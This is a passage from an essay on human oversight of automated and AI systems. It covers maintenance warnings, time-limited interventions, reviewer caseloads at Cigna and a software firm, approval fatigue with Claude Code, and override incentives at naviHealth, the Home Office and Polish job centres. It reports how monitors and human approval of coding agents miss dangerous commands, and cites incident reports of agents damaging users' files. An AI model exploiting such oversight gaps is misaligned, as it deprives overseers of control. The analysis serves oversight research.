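In the chassis division, middle managers expected many warnings to be inaccurate or not worth acting on, so they accepted that somebody would have to keep adjusting the system. They considered letting a few "key users" make these adjustments, because they feared that workers would otherwise manipulate the thresholds to reduce their own maintenance work. The key users would also decide who carried out maintenance and when, and nobody would be able to postpone a task or pass it on without their approval.

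Plant operators objected that key users would be too far from the machines. Interviewees also worried that key users would have too much to do and would decide out of mistrust rather than expertise. Under the alternative, the people who run, monitor and repair a machine can change the system immediately, but only as an experiment. A team of experienced operators, foremen and specialists from the workshops then discusses whether to make the change permanent. Managers resist this because such decisions can become informal and hard to trace.

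Each side's argument also served its own interests. Herrmann reports that managers feared the manipulation, not that it had happened. The fear is reasonable, since an operator who raises a threshold will have fewer machines to inspect whether or not the change is sound. Key users, by contrast, lose little from a false warning because they do not inspect the machines, much as the coal cutters on the conventional longwall lost nothing by leaving coal for the next group.

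A plant can address the managers' fear without taking away the operators' authority to experiment. If the software records every change and, as Herrmann and Nierhoff suggested, tests it against past warnings, a manager can see whether an operator has suppressed warnings of real faults. The division already split control over changes, with operators proposing them and others approving them.

### Meetings, explanations and three roles for AI

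Other patterns concern how people discuss an AI output. Researchers usually expect AI software to provide an explanation to a single user, but at the pump manufacturer several specialists put the explanation together, and one of them may then have to explain it to the customer. People in a meeting can also reach decisions that none of them would have made alone. For example, they might leave a doubtful part in a machine until the weekend and store a replacement next to it in case the part fails earlier.

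The three patterns from the literature give AI different roles. As a "teammate", a maintenance system would join the meeting, explain its warning and propose a solution. At the pump manufacturer, it might suggest new rules. Operators would no longer need to make the extra effort of passing on their experience with the system to colleagues. But people could lose control if the team also let the system schedule repairs and assign mechanics, so Herrmann insists that humans make the final decision.

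When AI is used as a "powerful tool", it supports one operator who draws conclusions alone. The organisation has to do little beyond providing initial training, but this approach depends on the tool being reliable, and an operator with nobody to consult may struggle with a complicated system.

When the system acts as a "sparring partner", operators respond to a warning by working out their own solution before they ask for the system's proposal, and then compare the two. This keeps them in practice, as Bainbridge recommended, and helps them learn where the system is better or worse than they are. The comparison takes extra time in every case, and Herrmann recommends this role mainly for training and for learning on the job.

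### Eight dimensions and the cost of effort

Herrmann lists eight dimensions on which a firm can integrate AI into its organisation, to help managers decide how far to go. Each has four levels of effort, from zero or low (1) to very high (4). He explicitly places the pump manufacturer on only one dimension, technical infrastructure, where adding rules to other software puts it at level 3. The other placements in the table follow from his description of the firm.

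| Dimension | Level 1 | Level 4 | Pump manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work processes | AI supports separate individual tasks | Partner firms redesign shared processes around AI | 2: AI supports a team's shared work |
| Technical infrastructure | AI runs only at individual workstations | The firm keeps developing its infrastructure from what it learns by using AI | 3: outliers lead to rules in other software |
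| Team structures | AI is not a team member | AI also coordinates teamwork | 1: AI is not a team member |
| Quality management | Tests at the introduction only | Continuous checks in all relevant processes | 3: technicians and analysts check outliers together |
| Explanations | Hardly necessary after the introduction | The whole firm uses them to justify decisions, also to partners | 3: specialists work them out together |
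| Improving the AI system | The supplier's task | A continuous task for the whole firm | 3: specialists improve it internally |
| Discussing AI use | Not intended | Systematic, across the firm and with partners | 3: regular meetings about one kind of work |
| Learning | During the introduction only | Across the firm and with partners | 3: part of the team's problem-solving |

The firm's staff interpret outliers together without treating the software as a colleague, so its level 1 for team structures is not a weakness. The levels measure effort, not quality, so adding them up would not produce a meaningful score. Herrmann does hypothesise that the more effort firms put into integration, the closer they come to the goals of human-centred AI, but he also discusses exceptions. Oversight is easier when AI is confined to individual tasks, and control becomes harder if a whole company uses AI as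 a team member.

Whether the effort is worthwhile depends partly on how reliable the system is. Suppose that inspecting a machine costs €50 and a needless repair costs €400. Inspecting the machine after every warning saves money if more than one warning in eight is false. If 40 out of 100 warnings are false, the inspections cost €5,000 and prevent €16,000 of needless repairs. If only five are false, the inspections cost the same but prevent just €2,000 of needless repairs, and the managers who wanted a supervisor to approve the steps would have a good case.

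This calculation assumes that inspections are always correct, and it leaves out what the plant learns from them. A plant that uses 40 false warnings to correct a rule saves money every month afterwards. If a plant stops inspecting because its warnings have become reliable, it may not notice when a new coolant makes them unreliable again. It could keep inspecting a random sample instead.

Herrmann similarly argues that a firm needs more organisational effort if its AI is unfinished, the problems are unusual, several people work on them together, or people adjust the AI's outputs instead of only accepting or rejecting them. He sees a choice between waiting until AI is highly reliable and using imperfect AI earlier with closer oversight. Earlier use suits firms that want to keep improving and can learn from the system's mistakes. He acknowledges that neither the patterns nor the table rests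 on empirical evidence, and that the chapter offers no method for measuring success.

Winby and Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)*, rank organisations on a single scale with five levels: initial, developing, defined, managed and optimising. At the lowest level, projects start without input from users. At the highest, users help design AI systems and the firm regularly updates these systems in response. Herrmann thinks a firm may have good reasons to stay at a low level of effort, whereas Winby and Xu expect it to move up. One of their main methods is deliberation, a structured discussion in which people from different departments weigh the options for a system and the work around it. They recommend holding these discussions in a "design lab", typically over two or three two-week rounds.

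Many of Winby and Xu's metrics count activities, such as the percentage of stakeholders who have had training or the number of compliance checks. A firm could score well on these even if its reviewers approved everything. Winby and Xu recognise that human-centred outcomes are hard to measure and that ethics boards, audits and training compete with other priorities for money.

Winby and Xu give two examples, both at level 2. The Mayo Clinic used AI to predict how long appointments would last, and its staff could change the suggested schedules. IBM used AI to estimate which employees might leave, and its personnel staff could question the results. Winby and Xu say that scheduling accuracy at the clinic improved by 18%, but they describe no comparison that separates the effect of the human-centred process from that of the software. The works they cite for these cases date from 2022 and 2023,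 before they published the model. The examples therefore illustrate level 2 but cannot show that a firm benefits from using the model or from reaching a higher level.

### Intervening for a limited time

People sometimes need to depart from an automated process without stopping it or permanently changing it. Herrmann uses the term "intervenability" for systems that systematically allow such temporary interventions.

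He illustrates the need for it with emergency braking assistants in lorries. When a car joins the motorway just in front of a lorry, the assistant may brake unnecessarily, so some drivers switch it off and sometimes forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended the assistant for a preset time would avoid this, because the assistant would switch itself back on and signal that it had. An emergency stop does not meet the same need, because restarting a process can be slow and expensive. People may therefore let a doubtful process run or find an unofficial way around it.

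Herrmann ranks interventions on six levels by the mental effort they require. In a warehouse system that orders goods automatically, a level 1 intervention is to hold back a single order until a storm has passed. At level 2, the user enters the special requirements of an emergency, and at level 3, the user changes a rule for the current case. At level 4, the user experiments with a change to see what happens. At level 5, the change applies to certain future cases, such as all orders from a supplier that has not yet updated its warranties, so the user learns only later whether it worked. At level 6, one intervention affects several connected processes, and the user has to anticipate the side effects. Herrmann derived this ranking from a psychological theory of how people plan their actions and has not tested it.

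The system should show everyone affected by an intervention when it begins and ends, and what the human and the software each control in the meantime. If the owner of a smart home overrides an alarm, for example, the security service must be able to verify that the owner did it. Employees should also record why they intervened.

The time limit matters for the same reason that the dial on an office coffee machine should reset after each cup. Someone who wants a stronger coffee changes only their own cup, and the next person doesn't have to check the setting. But if nearly everyone turns the dial the same way, the office should change the standard setting. Similarly, if lorry drivers press the button at every slip road, the manufacturer could have the assistant recognise slip roads from map data, suspend itself there and warn the driver.

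Herrmann does not say how many similar interventions should lead people to reconfigure a system. That decision should depend on how serious each error is as well as how often people correct it. In one of his examples, a system for detecting benefit fraud wrongly flags almost everyone with dual citizenship as suspicious. If reviewers corrected the cases one by one, people would remain under suspicion until a reviewer reached their file, and some cases might never be corrected. Users may make small adjustments themselves or pass a proposal to specialists. The AI system may also suggest changes, but Herrmann wants people to make the final decision and everyone affected to be able to understand it.

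He knows of individual functions that work this way, such as the party mode of a heating system, but of no complete interface for interventions. Such an interface would also be hard to test in a laboratory, because people need it for exceptional problems that researchers cannot easily plan or repeat.

### Oversight as a job

A person may be able to intervene and still find the job so dull that they stop paying attention. Herrmann summarises principles from research on work design, which studies the content and organisation of people's tasks. People should have complete tasks that run from preparation to checking the result, with varied demands, freedom to decide how to do the work, feedback on how well it went and contact with other people. The supervisor who only approves steps has little of this, whereas the technician at the pump manufacturer investigates a problem and discusses it with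 an analyst, and the answer may become a rule.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied how people experience such a job. They held four workshops with a total of twelve computer scientists and psychologists, all of whom had graded student work. Each group met twice for two hours. At the first meeting, participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed what they had done and what support they needed. At the second, they designed a better interface on paper.

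Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI system's. They later judged this inefficient, and many described the task as frustrating, boring or useless. Some felt guilty about taking points away from students. One participant looked instead for students whom the system might have failed by mistake, and had a better experience than the rest of the group. Some participants concentrated on answers with zero or full marks, where they expected more errors, or on answers that were easy or fun to check.

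These approaches make the work more manageable, but they also determine which errors people find. A reviewer who looks only at failed students will miss undeserved passes. One participant wanted to start with the answers the system was least confident about. This would help only if the system's confidence matched its accuracy.

The participants wanted to understand their role and the AI system's strengths and weaknesses, contribute something meaningful, and have contact with colleagues. One group designed a "Board of Shame" for sharing unusual answers. Several wanted to talk to the AI system as they would to a colleague, and one group gave it the form of a penguin. Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like appearance could bias reviewers or make them rely on the system too much.

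Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting individual answers because it drew them back into grading. Some participants gave up the ability to correct a mark directly, preferring to ask the AI system to reassess it. They accepted less freedom in return for a clearer role, which complicates Herrmann's view that workers benefit from more ways to influence an output. However, a reviewer who can only request a reassessment depends on the system to correct its own mistake.

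Faas and colleagues combined these findings with SMART, an established model of work design (stimulating work, mastery, autonomy, relationships and tolerable demands), to produce twelve points for designers to consider. These include variety of skills, freedom over when and how to work, feedback on the effect of corrections, and protection from overload. They did not turn the points into fixed rules because the aims can conflict. For example, more feedback about the students affected may give the work meaning but also make the responsibility harder to bear.

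Their study shows how a small group reacted to one short task. It did not test the new interfaces or measure whether participants who enjoyed the work found more errors. A day of real oversight might also be more tedious than 20 minutes in a workshop. Some evidence from workplaces supports a similar conclusion. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a review of research on work with AI, cites a manufacturing study in which workers' sense that they could influence AI-supported decisions was the best predictor of their psychological wellbeing and continued engagement with AI. This is an association, and satisfied workers might also be more inclined to feel that they have influence. According to the review, evidence on how organisations divide decisions between people and AI is limited.

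### What workers change when they take part

In Germany, employees have a legal right to take part in some of these choices. The Works Constitution Act makes technology that can monitor employees' performance or behaviour subject to co-determination, so the employer has to negotiate it with the works council. A maintenance system that recorded who dismissed each warning could fall under this rule, even though its purpose is to monitor machines. The council could then negotiate over who may see the records, which matters to operators who expect managers to hold dismissed warnings against them.

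*AI-Augmented Human Resource Management?* (2026), a study of German companies, included three group discussions with works and staff council representatives and their advisers, who are typically outside specialists hired for complex subjects such as AI. One difficulty for councils is that one department or firm may develop a tool, another introduce it and another use it, so the employer who negotiates with the council may be unable to change how the tool works. Discussions like these can show how councils try to influence AI, but showing what they achieved would require comparing systems before and after the negotiations.

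Participation had more visible results in two of the cases above. The graders removed the accept button from their design, which they might not have thought of without first trying the task, but the design existed only on paper. At the pump manufacturer, technicians' judgements became rules in software that the firm uses. The technicians had this influence because interpreting outliers and proposing improvements were part of their everyday work, so their influence continued after the system went into operation.

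## Caseload and the time available for review

Reviewers need time for each case, whatever role the organisation gives them. AI tends to reduce that time because software can produce recommendations much faster than an organisation can hire people to check them.

### The arithmetic of a working day

The figures in this example are illustrative. A reviewer who works seven hours a day has 8.4 minutes for each of 50 cases. If AI raises the caseload to 500 and the organisation hires nobody, about 50 seconds remain for each. Suppose that 2% of the recommendations are wrong, and that the reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones with 8.4 minutes per case but only 10% with 50 seconds. The number of errors missed each day is

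cases × share that are wrong × (1 − chance of catching an error).

If 2% of the AI's recommendations are wrong and a reviewer with 50 cases a day misses 40% of those errors, 50 × 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.4 errors a day get through. If the same reviewer has 500 cases and misses 90% of the errors, 500 × 0.02 × 0.9 = 9 get through. The caseload has risen tenfold and the missed errors more than twentyfold. At the original 40% miss rate, four errors a day would have got through, so the other five come from hurried checking.

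The same reviewer now catches one error a day instead of 0.6. An organisation that counted only the errors its reviewers caught would therefore conclude that review had improved.

How much accuracy falls as review time shrinks depends on the task. Fifty seconds may be enough to notice a wrong date, but not to find out whether a patient's history justifies an unusual test. Reviewers can also pass most cases at a glance and study a few closely, but this helps only if they can quickly tell which cases need study.

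### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported an extreme case at the American health insurer Cigna. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for each diagnosis. It sent claims that did not match to Cigna's doctors for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

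According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which would have taken almost ten years at 50 cases a day.

The high caseload of Cigna's doctors was a result of removing the review. Alan Muney, the former executive who helped create the system, explained that an ordinary denial had to pass a nurse and a doctor. Former executives put the cost of this process at up to a few hundred dollars, so it had been cheaper to pay small claims. PxDx made it worthwhile to deny them because nobody had to read the file. In 2014, for example, when Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million. Muney said that reviewing each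 denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors.

Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and called it "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Hilton's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (2025) quotes a later statement in which the company said PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm". In the same statement, Cigna said that PxDx is used only after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care, and that most patients pay nothing extra even if Cigna denies the claim. Whether or not PxDx counts as AI, it gave the doctors a software recommendation to review.

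The investigation does not show how many denials were wrong. If the list was good, most of the denials may have been correct. But if the former employees are right that the doctors decided without opening patients' files, the doctors did not exercise judgement, because nothing in a file could have changed their decision.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. According to Hilton, Judge Dale Drozd ruled in March 2025 that three of the plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx, because Cigna had presented evidence that it had not used PxDx to process their insurance claims. He let other parts of the lawsuit continue, including a claim for breach of fiduciary duty. The patients' insurance plan required a medical director, as Cigna calls these doctors, to decide whether treatment was necessary. Cigna argued that its process met this requirement, but Drozd rejected its reading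 of the plan, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He ruled on whether the plaintiffs had alleged enough to proceed, and did not decide what the doctors had actually done. By August 2026, when the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027, and a second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

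Cigna's doctors also had little time for some of the cases they did examine individually. A later article by the same news organisations (republished by the doctors' group PNHP) reports that Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive procedure in advance. Some doctors objected that they could not review such cases well in that time.

### A company that doubled its output

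Few organisations publish records that show how review changes as volume grows. For *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He, Agarwal and colleagues analysed such records from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests. These are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before someone merges them into the product. The records cover 196,212 pull requests made by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

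The company reached its target in the tenth month. The total number of changes rose even further, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to review, and the changes were also larger.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
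| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Changes merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. This suggests that reviewers had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review and approved the additional changes without commenting. They may still have read the code, since a good change may need no comment. But the number of changes that no person reviewed at all must have risen about ninefold, because their share grew from 11% to 32% while the total number of changes tripled.

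Careful review did not get faster either. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of changes that received a written comment took at least 63 hours from first draft to merging, compared with about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by sending more changes to AI tools instead of human reviewers, and later also to automatic approval.

The share of reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier one, stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were also not disproportionately likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality. That is reasonable, because if reviewers had begun to approve code that obviously broke the product, developers would probably have had to revert more of it.

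A flat revert rate is weak evidence about the quality of review. A revert happens only after somebody notices a problem, and people who read less code may notice fewer problems. Developers may repair a faulty change instead of undoing it, and some defects, such as security holes or code that is hard to maintain, can go unnoticed for months. When the number of changes triples, a flat rate also means three times as many reverts. Even if code quality did hold up, the cause could be good AI reviewers, better AI-written code or that the old human reviews had caught little. The merge rate is no better a measure, because it depends on how strict the reviewers are.

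The evidence comes from one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools and many new projects, where developers chose when to start using AI. The findings on review are also descriptive, with no similar company for comparison. They do show how a company can meet an output target while the time for review runs short, because the target counted only merged changes.

### Approving what AI agents do

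Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software on a person's behalf, create another kind of caseload. Hundreds of times in a session, a user may have to answer requests for permission to delete a file or run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of such requests. Most of these requests are probably for harmless commands, so the high approval rate alone does not show carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work, so they seem willing to disagree when a request is rarer and more substantial.

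Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent on a mock project, and at one point replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw the command early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. So the number of earlier approvals seems to matter as well as the time available for each. The testers had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than usual. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with its own automated check, so an independent replication would be valuable.

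People's review habits also change over months. Resilient Cyber, summarising an earlier Anthropic study, reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They have partly moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

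In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), Yu, Jia and colleagues followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths of the reviews. The researchers think habit under a growing workload explains this best, partly because approval of code written by people fell over the same period. But better AI-written code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not measure its quality.

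Developers' accounts support the workload explanation. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code, and 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among those who reviewed code carefully, the share who did this was almost as high, at 61%. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

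More time would not help with every request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working on users' files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched off the requests. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files, so even a patient user could not easily have judged it.

### Caps, grading, sampling and monitoring

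An organisation that cannot review every case carefully has to decide what to give up. The table uses the same illustrative 500 cases, ten of which are wrong, and the same assumption that a reviewer catches 60% of errors when given 8.4 minutes per case and 10% when given 50 seconds.

| Arrangement | Hours of review | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer checks all 500 | 7 | 1 | 9 |
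| Ten reviewers check 50 each | 70 | 6 | 4 |
| One reviewer checks 50 at random | 7 | 0.6 | 9.4 |
| One reviewer checks the 50 riskiest, which include five of the errors | 7 | 3 | 7 |

A cap on caseload gives the best result here but requires the most reviewer time. The other nine reviewers catch five more errors for 63 more hours of work, or nearly 13 hours per error. That time is well spent if an error could kill a patient, but not if the errors are trivial. Without more staff, a cap creates a queue, and the software company would have had to give up part of its doubled output. A cap also doesn't ensure that reviewers use the extra time. Anthropic's results suggest limiting how many requests a person answers in a row, as well as how many they handle in a day. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals, but none of the studies here tested such measures.

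An organisation can match review to the stakes, giving careful attention to the cases where an error would do the most harm and little or none to the rest. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, so that the choice does not depend on who is busy that day. In the table, careful review of 50 selected cases catches more errors than quick review of all 500 if the selection contains at least two of the ten errors. An organisation that selects cases by possible harm instead of likelihood of error may catch fewer errors but more serious ones.

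If someone grading cases puts a dangerous one in the wrong group, nobody is likely to notice. Grading also depends on whose stakes are counted. PxDx concentrated on tests that cost a few hundred dollars, and Cigna argued, according to an interview on the public broadcaster OPB, that this left its doctors more time for complex cases. A few hundred dollars is a small amount for an insurer but can be a large one for a patient. Organisations also cannot assume that people will give riskier cases more attention. In Wu and colleagues' survey, half of the developers said they required extra human review for high-risk changes. Yet for most types of action, developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than others did.

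Of the approaches in the table, random sampling catches the fewest errors, fewer even than hurried review of everything. But it lets the organisation estimate roughly how often the system is wrong. If the reviewer checked 50 random cases a day for 20 days, they would find about 12 errors, or about 24 if the error rate doubled. This is useful where one discovery leads to a correction that prevents many later errors, such as a change to a maintenance system's rules. It does not help people whose cases fall outside the sample.

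Organisations may rely on appeals to protect the people affected by their decisions. This saves reviewers' time but requires those people to spend time appealing. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. One who did, a doctor named Nick van Terheyden, had to go through an internal appeal and then an independent review before Cigna paid for his $350 blood test, more than seven months after he had it.

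Monitoring removes most individual approvals. Under Anthropic's new default, an automated check blocks actions it classifies as dangerous and lets the rest proceed, while the user can watch and interrupt. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, far more than the testers did. It still let through 116 of the 1,053, and a user who relied on monitoring might discover the damage only afterwards. Discovering it late is acceptable if someone can undo the action, but not if the action deleted the only copy of a database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

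People who monitor a system that rarely fails also find it hard to stay attentive, the problem Bainbridge described. Someone who has stopped approving actions needs at least a record of them to notice a pattern or trace a fault. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited what their agents did.

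## Targets, blame and the authority to disagree

Reviewers may accept a recommendation they believe is wrong, even when they have enough time to study the case and their organisation has given them full authority to override it. They have a personal reason to accept if overriding means an extra form, a missed target or an awkward talk with a supervisor, and accepting means none of these.

### What an override costs the reviewer

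A simple calculation illustrates how strong that reason can be, though it does not describe how real reviewers decide. Let F be the reviewer's loss from following a wrong recommendation, O the loss from overriding a right one, and k the effort of justifying an override. The losses can include guilt as well as blame or lost pay, as long as the reviewer weighs them all on the same scale.

Suppose the reviewer believes that the recommendation is wrong with probability p. Following it then costs pF on average. Overriding it costs (1 − p)O, for the cases in which the recommendation was right after all, plus k, which the reviewer pays every time. Overriding is the cheaper choice if pF is greater than (1 − p)O + k, which rearranges to

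p > (O + k)/(F + O).

| Reviewer's position | F | O | k | Believed chance of error above which overriding pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes cost the same | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| Following a wrong recommendation costs little | 2 | 10 | 0 | 83% |
| The same, and overrides need a justification | 2 | 10 | 2 | 100% |
| Overriding a right recommendation costs little | 10 | 2 | 0 | 17% |

At 100%, overriding never pays. Even a reviewer who is certain that the recommendation is wrong only breaks even.

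F can be low even if the organisation penalises both mistakes equally. Suppose the penalty for either is 10, but supervisors examine every override and discover only one in five wrong acceptances. The reviewer's expected loss from following a wrong recommendation is 10 × 1/5 = 2, which gives the threshold of 83%.

Suppose this reviewer has 100 cases and correctly believes that each recommendation has a 70% chance of being wrong. Because 70% is below the threshold, the reviewer accepts all 100 and makes about 70 mistakes. A reviewer with a threshold of 50% would override all of them and make about 30.

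A high threshold also discourages reviewers from looking for evidence. If nothing in a file could make an override worthwhile, reading it is wasted effort. Reviewers then stop exercising judgement, even though they still have the authority to override.

### A target for following the prediction

Some burdens, such as a target for agreeing with the software, fall on a reviewer for every override, whether it was right or wrong. They act like k in the formula.

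UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, owns naviHealth, which manages nursing-home care for Medicare Advantage plans. These plans are privately run alternatives to Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled people. naviHealth's nH Predict software compares a patient with a database of six million earlier patients and estimates how many days they will need in a nursing home. Case managers collected the medical records, ran the software and either argued for more days or recommended that payment stop. A doctor employed as a medical reviewer made the final decision, so the process had two humans in the loop.

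Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents that set targets for the case managers. In 2022, the combined stays of each manager's patients had to remain within 3% of the days that nH Predict had estimated. In 2023, the margin fell to less than 1%. If the software estimated a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays then had to total less than 101 days.

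Former employees said they could be disciplined for missing the target, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said the company fired her partly for missing the target and partly for missing paperwork deadlines. When patients appealed against a denial, which usually added days to their stay, managers asked what had gone wrong. Ross and Herman had earlier reported that some managers questioned whether employees who repeatedly asked for longer stays needed retraining. Lynch and two other case managers said that most of their requests for extensions failed anyway. A case manager who requested an extension therefore risked a worse record with little chance of helping the patient.

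The company said it was false that naviHealth gives employees incentives to use a tool to deny care. It said medical directors make decisions according to Medicare's criteria, and that it judges employees on many factors. A spokesperson added that the 1% target used company-wide data and did not apply to any individual patient's care. If a case manager missed the target, supervisors would look more closely at the reasons. Another spokesperson told KFF Health News that the predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only".

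A 1% margin makes sense only for large numbers of patients, so it matters a great deal whether the target applied to the whole company or to each case manager. One case manager had 27 patients on their list. Suppose the software allots each of them 17 days, or 459 in total, so that the margin is less than five days. Suppose also that its estimates are right on average, but individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of six days. Chance alone would then take the total over the limit about 44% of the time, even if every patient left on exactly the right day. A single patient can also use up the whole margin. A nursing-home association told the Senate about a patient whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran 16 days beyond the 13.2 days the software had allotted.

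Across many thousands of patients, such differences would almost cancel out, and a persistent overrun would be a good reason to examine the predictions or how staff used them. The company's explanation therefore describes a sensible use of the figure. However, one of the documents listed the target among one case manager's performance goals for 2023, and a staff presentation showed case managers' monthly results against it. This supports the former employees' account that the target affected them personally.

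UnitedHealth had some reason to limit long stays. For decades, nursing homes had increased their profits by keeping patients longer than necessary, and most people would rather recover at home, where the risk of infection is lower. Several former employees considered the software helpful and objected only to how managers used it. The target did not eliminate disagreement, and the case managers in the presentation, who met it early in 2023, exceeded it by the summer. The documents do not show how many denials were wrong.

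Healthcare Dive reported that plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, citing STAT's investigation. The company denied using nH Predict to decide on coverage and said the lawsuit had no merit. In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. These concerned the insurer's policy documents, according to which clinical staff and doctors made the decisions. As in the Cigna case, the ruling did not decide how the company had treated its patients.

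### Reasons for rejecting but not for accepting

An organisation can make overriding a recommendation more work without setting a target. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which applies fixed rules to people's records and recommends which immigration action officials should consider next. In November 2024, the *Guardian* reported that officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but not why they accepted one. Its report relied on training material that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained from the Home Office.

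The *Decision notice* (2024) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information, settled a dispute over the release of documents. In that dispute, the Home Office said that it set no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encouraged staff to reject any they considered inappropriate. It also said that accepting a recommendation did not by itself lead to action, because an official still had to enter the action in the main casework system.

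This last point complicates the criticism, because the formula depends on the difference in effort between the two choices. If accepting a recommendation also means making an entry in a second system, k may be smaller than the written explanation suggests. It could even be negative if the explanation takes ten seconds and the entry takes a minute. But a written explanation also gives a supervisor something to criticise, while an entry in the casework system only records that the official did what the software recommended.

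The ICO accepted the Home Office's description of the tool, but only to decide whether the Home Office could withhold information. It did not examine how often officials rejected recommendations or what happened to those who did. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, filed with the ICO in August 2025, raises the separate question of whether IPIC and a second tool comply with data protection law.

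Figures on overrides do exist for a Polish system with a similar imbalance. From 2014 to 2019, software in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles by scoring the answers to 24 questions, most of which a clerk asked in an interview. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help, such as training and subsidised jobs, while job centres had little to offer those in the third. Clerks could change the profile, but *Changing social citizenship through information technology* notes that the software recorded any change and required them to type a justification.

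Clerks seldom overrode the result. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics put the share of overrides at just under 1%. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) gives a figure below 4%. AlgorithmWatch reports that most clerks who accepted the result lacked the time to consider it in detail, and that they also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned their decision. In the formula, the typed justification and the time it took raised k, and the fear of repercussions raised O.

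There are reasons to doubt that the low rate of overrides in Poland reflects good recommendations. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres described profiling as useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. These opinions concern the system as a whole, so they do not show that clerks considered any particular profile wrong. It was also unclear what a right profile would have been. Internal documents show that the labour ministry had adjusted the scoring so that about 60% of people would fall into the second profile and the rest would divide equally between the other two. A clerk who thought a person needed more help was disagreeing with a budget decision as well as an assessment of that person.

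The official figures also miss some of the disagreement. Clerks sometimes chose their answers to the interview questions so that the software would produce the profile they wanted. For example, they had to choose a person's main obstacle to finding work from 22 options, and often more than one might have fitted. Changing an answer had the same effect as an override but required no justification, and the statistics counted the result as agreement.

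*How context matters (2025)*, a later study of the Polish system, groups the influences on clerks' oversight into policy, organisation, professional standards and technology. AlgorithmWatch found large differences between local offices that used the same software. In many places the computer's result was effectively the decision, while in others it was only one part of a wider assessment. The rule on justifications was the same everywhere, so it cannot explain these differences. Local managers and customs must have affected how hard clerks found it to override the software.

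### Moral crumple zones

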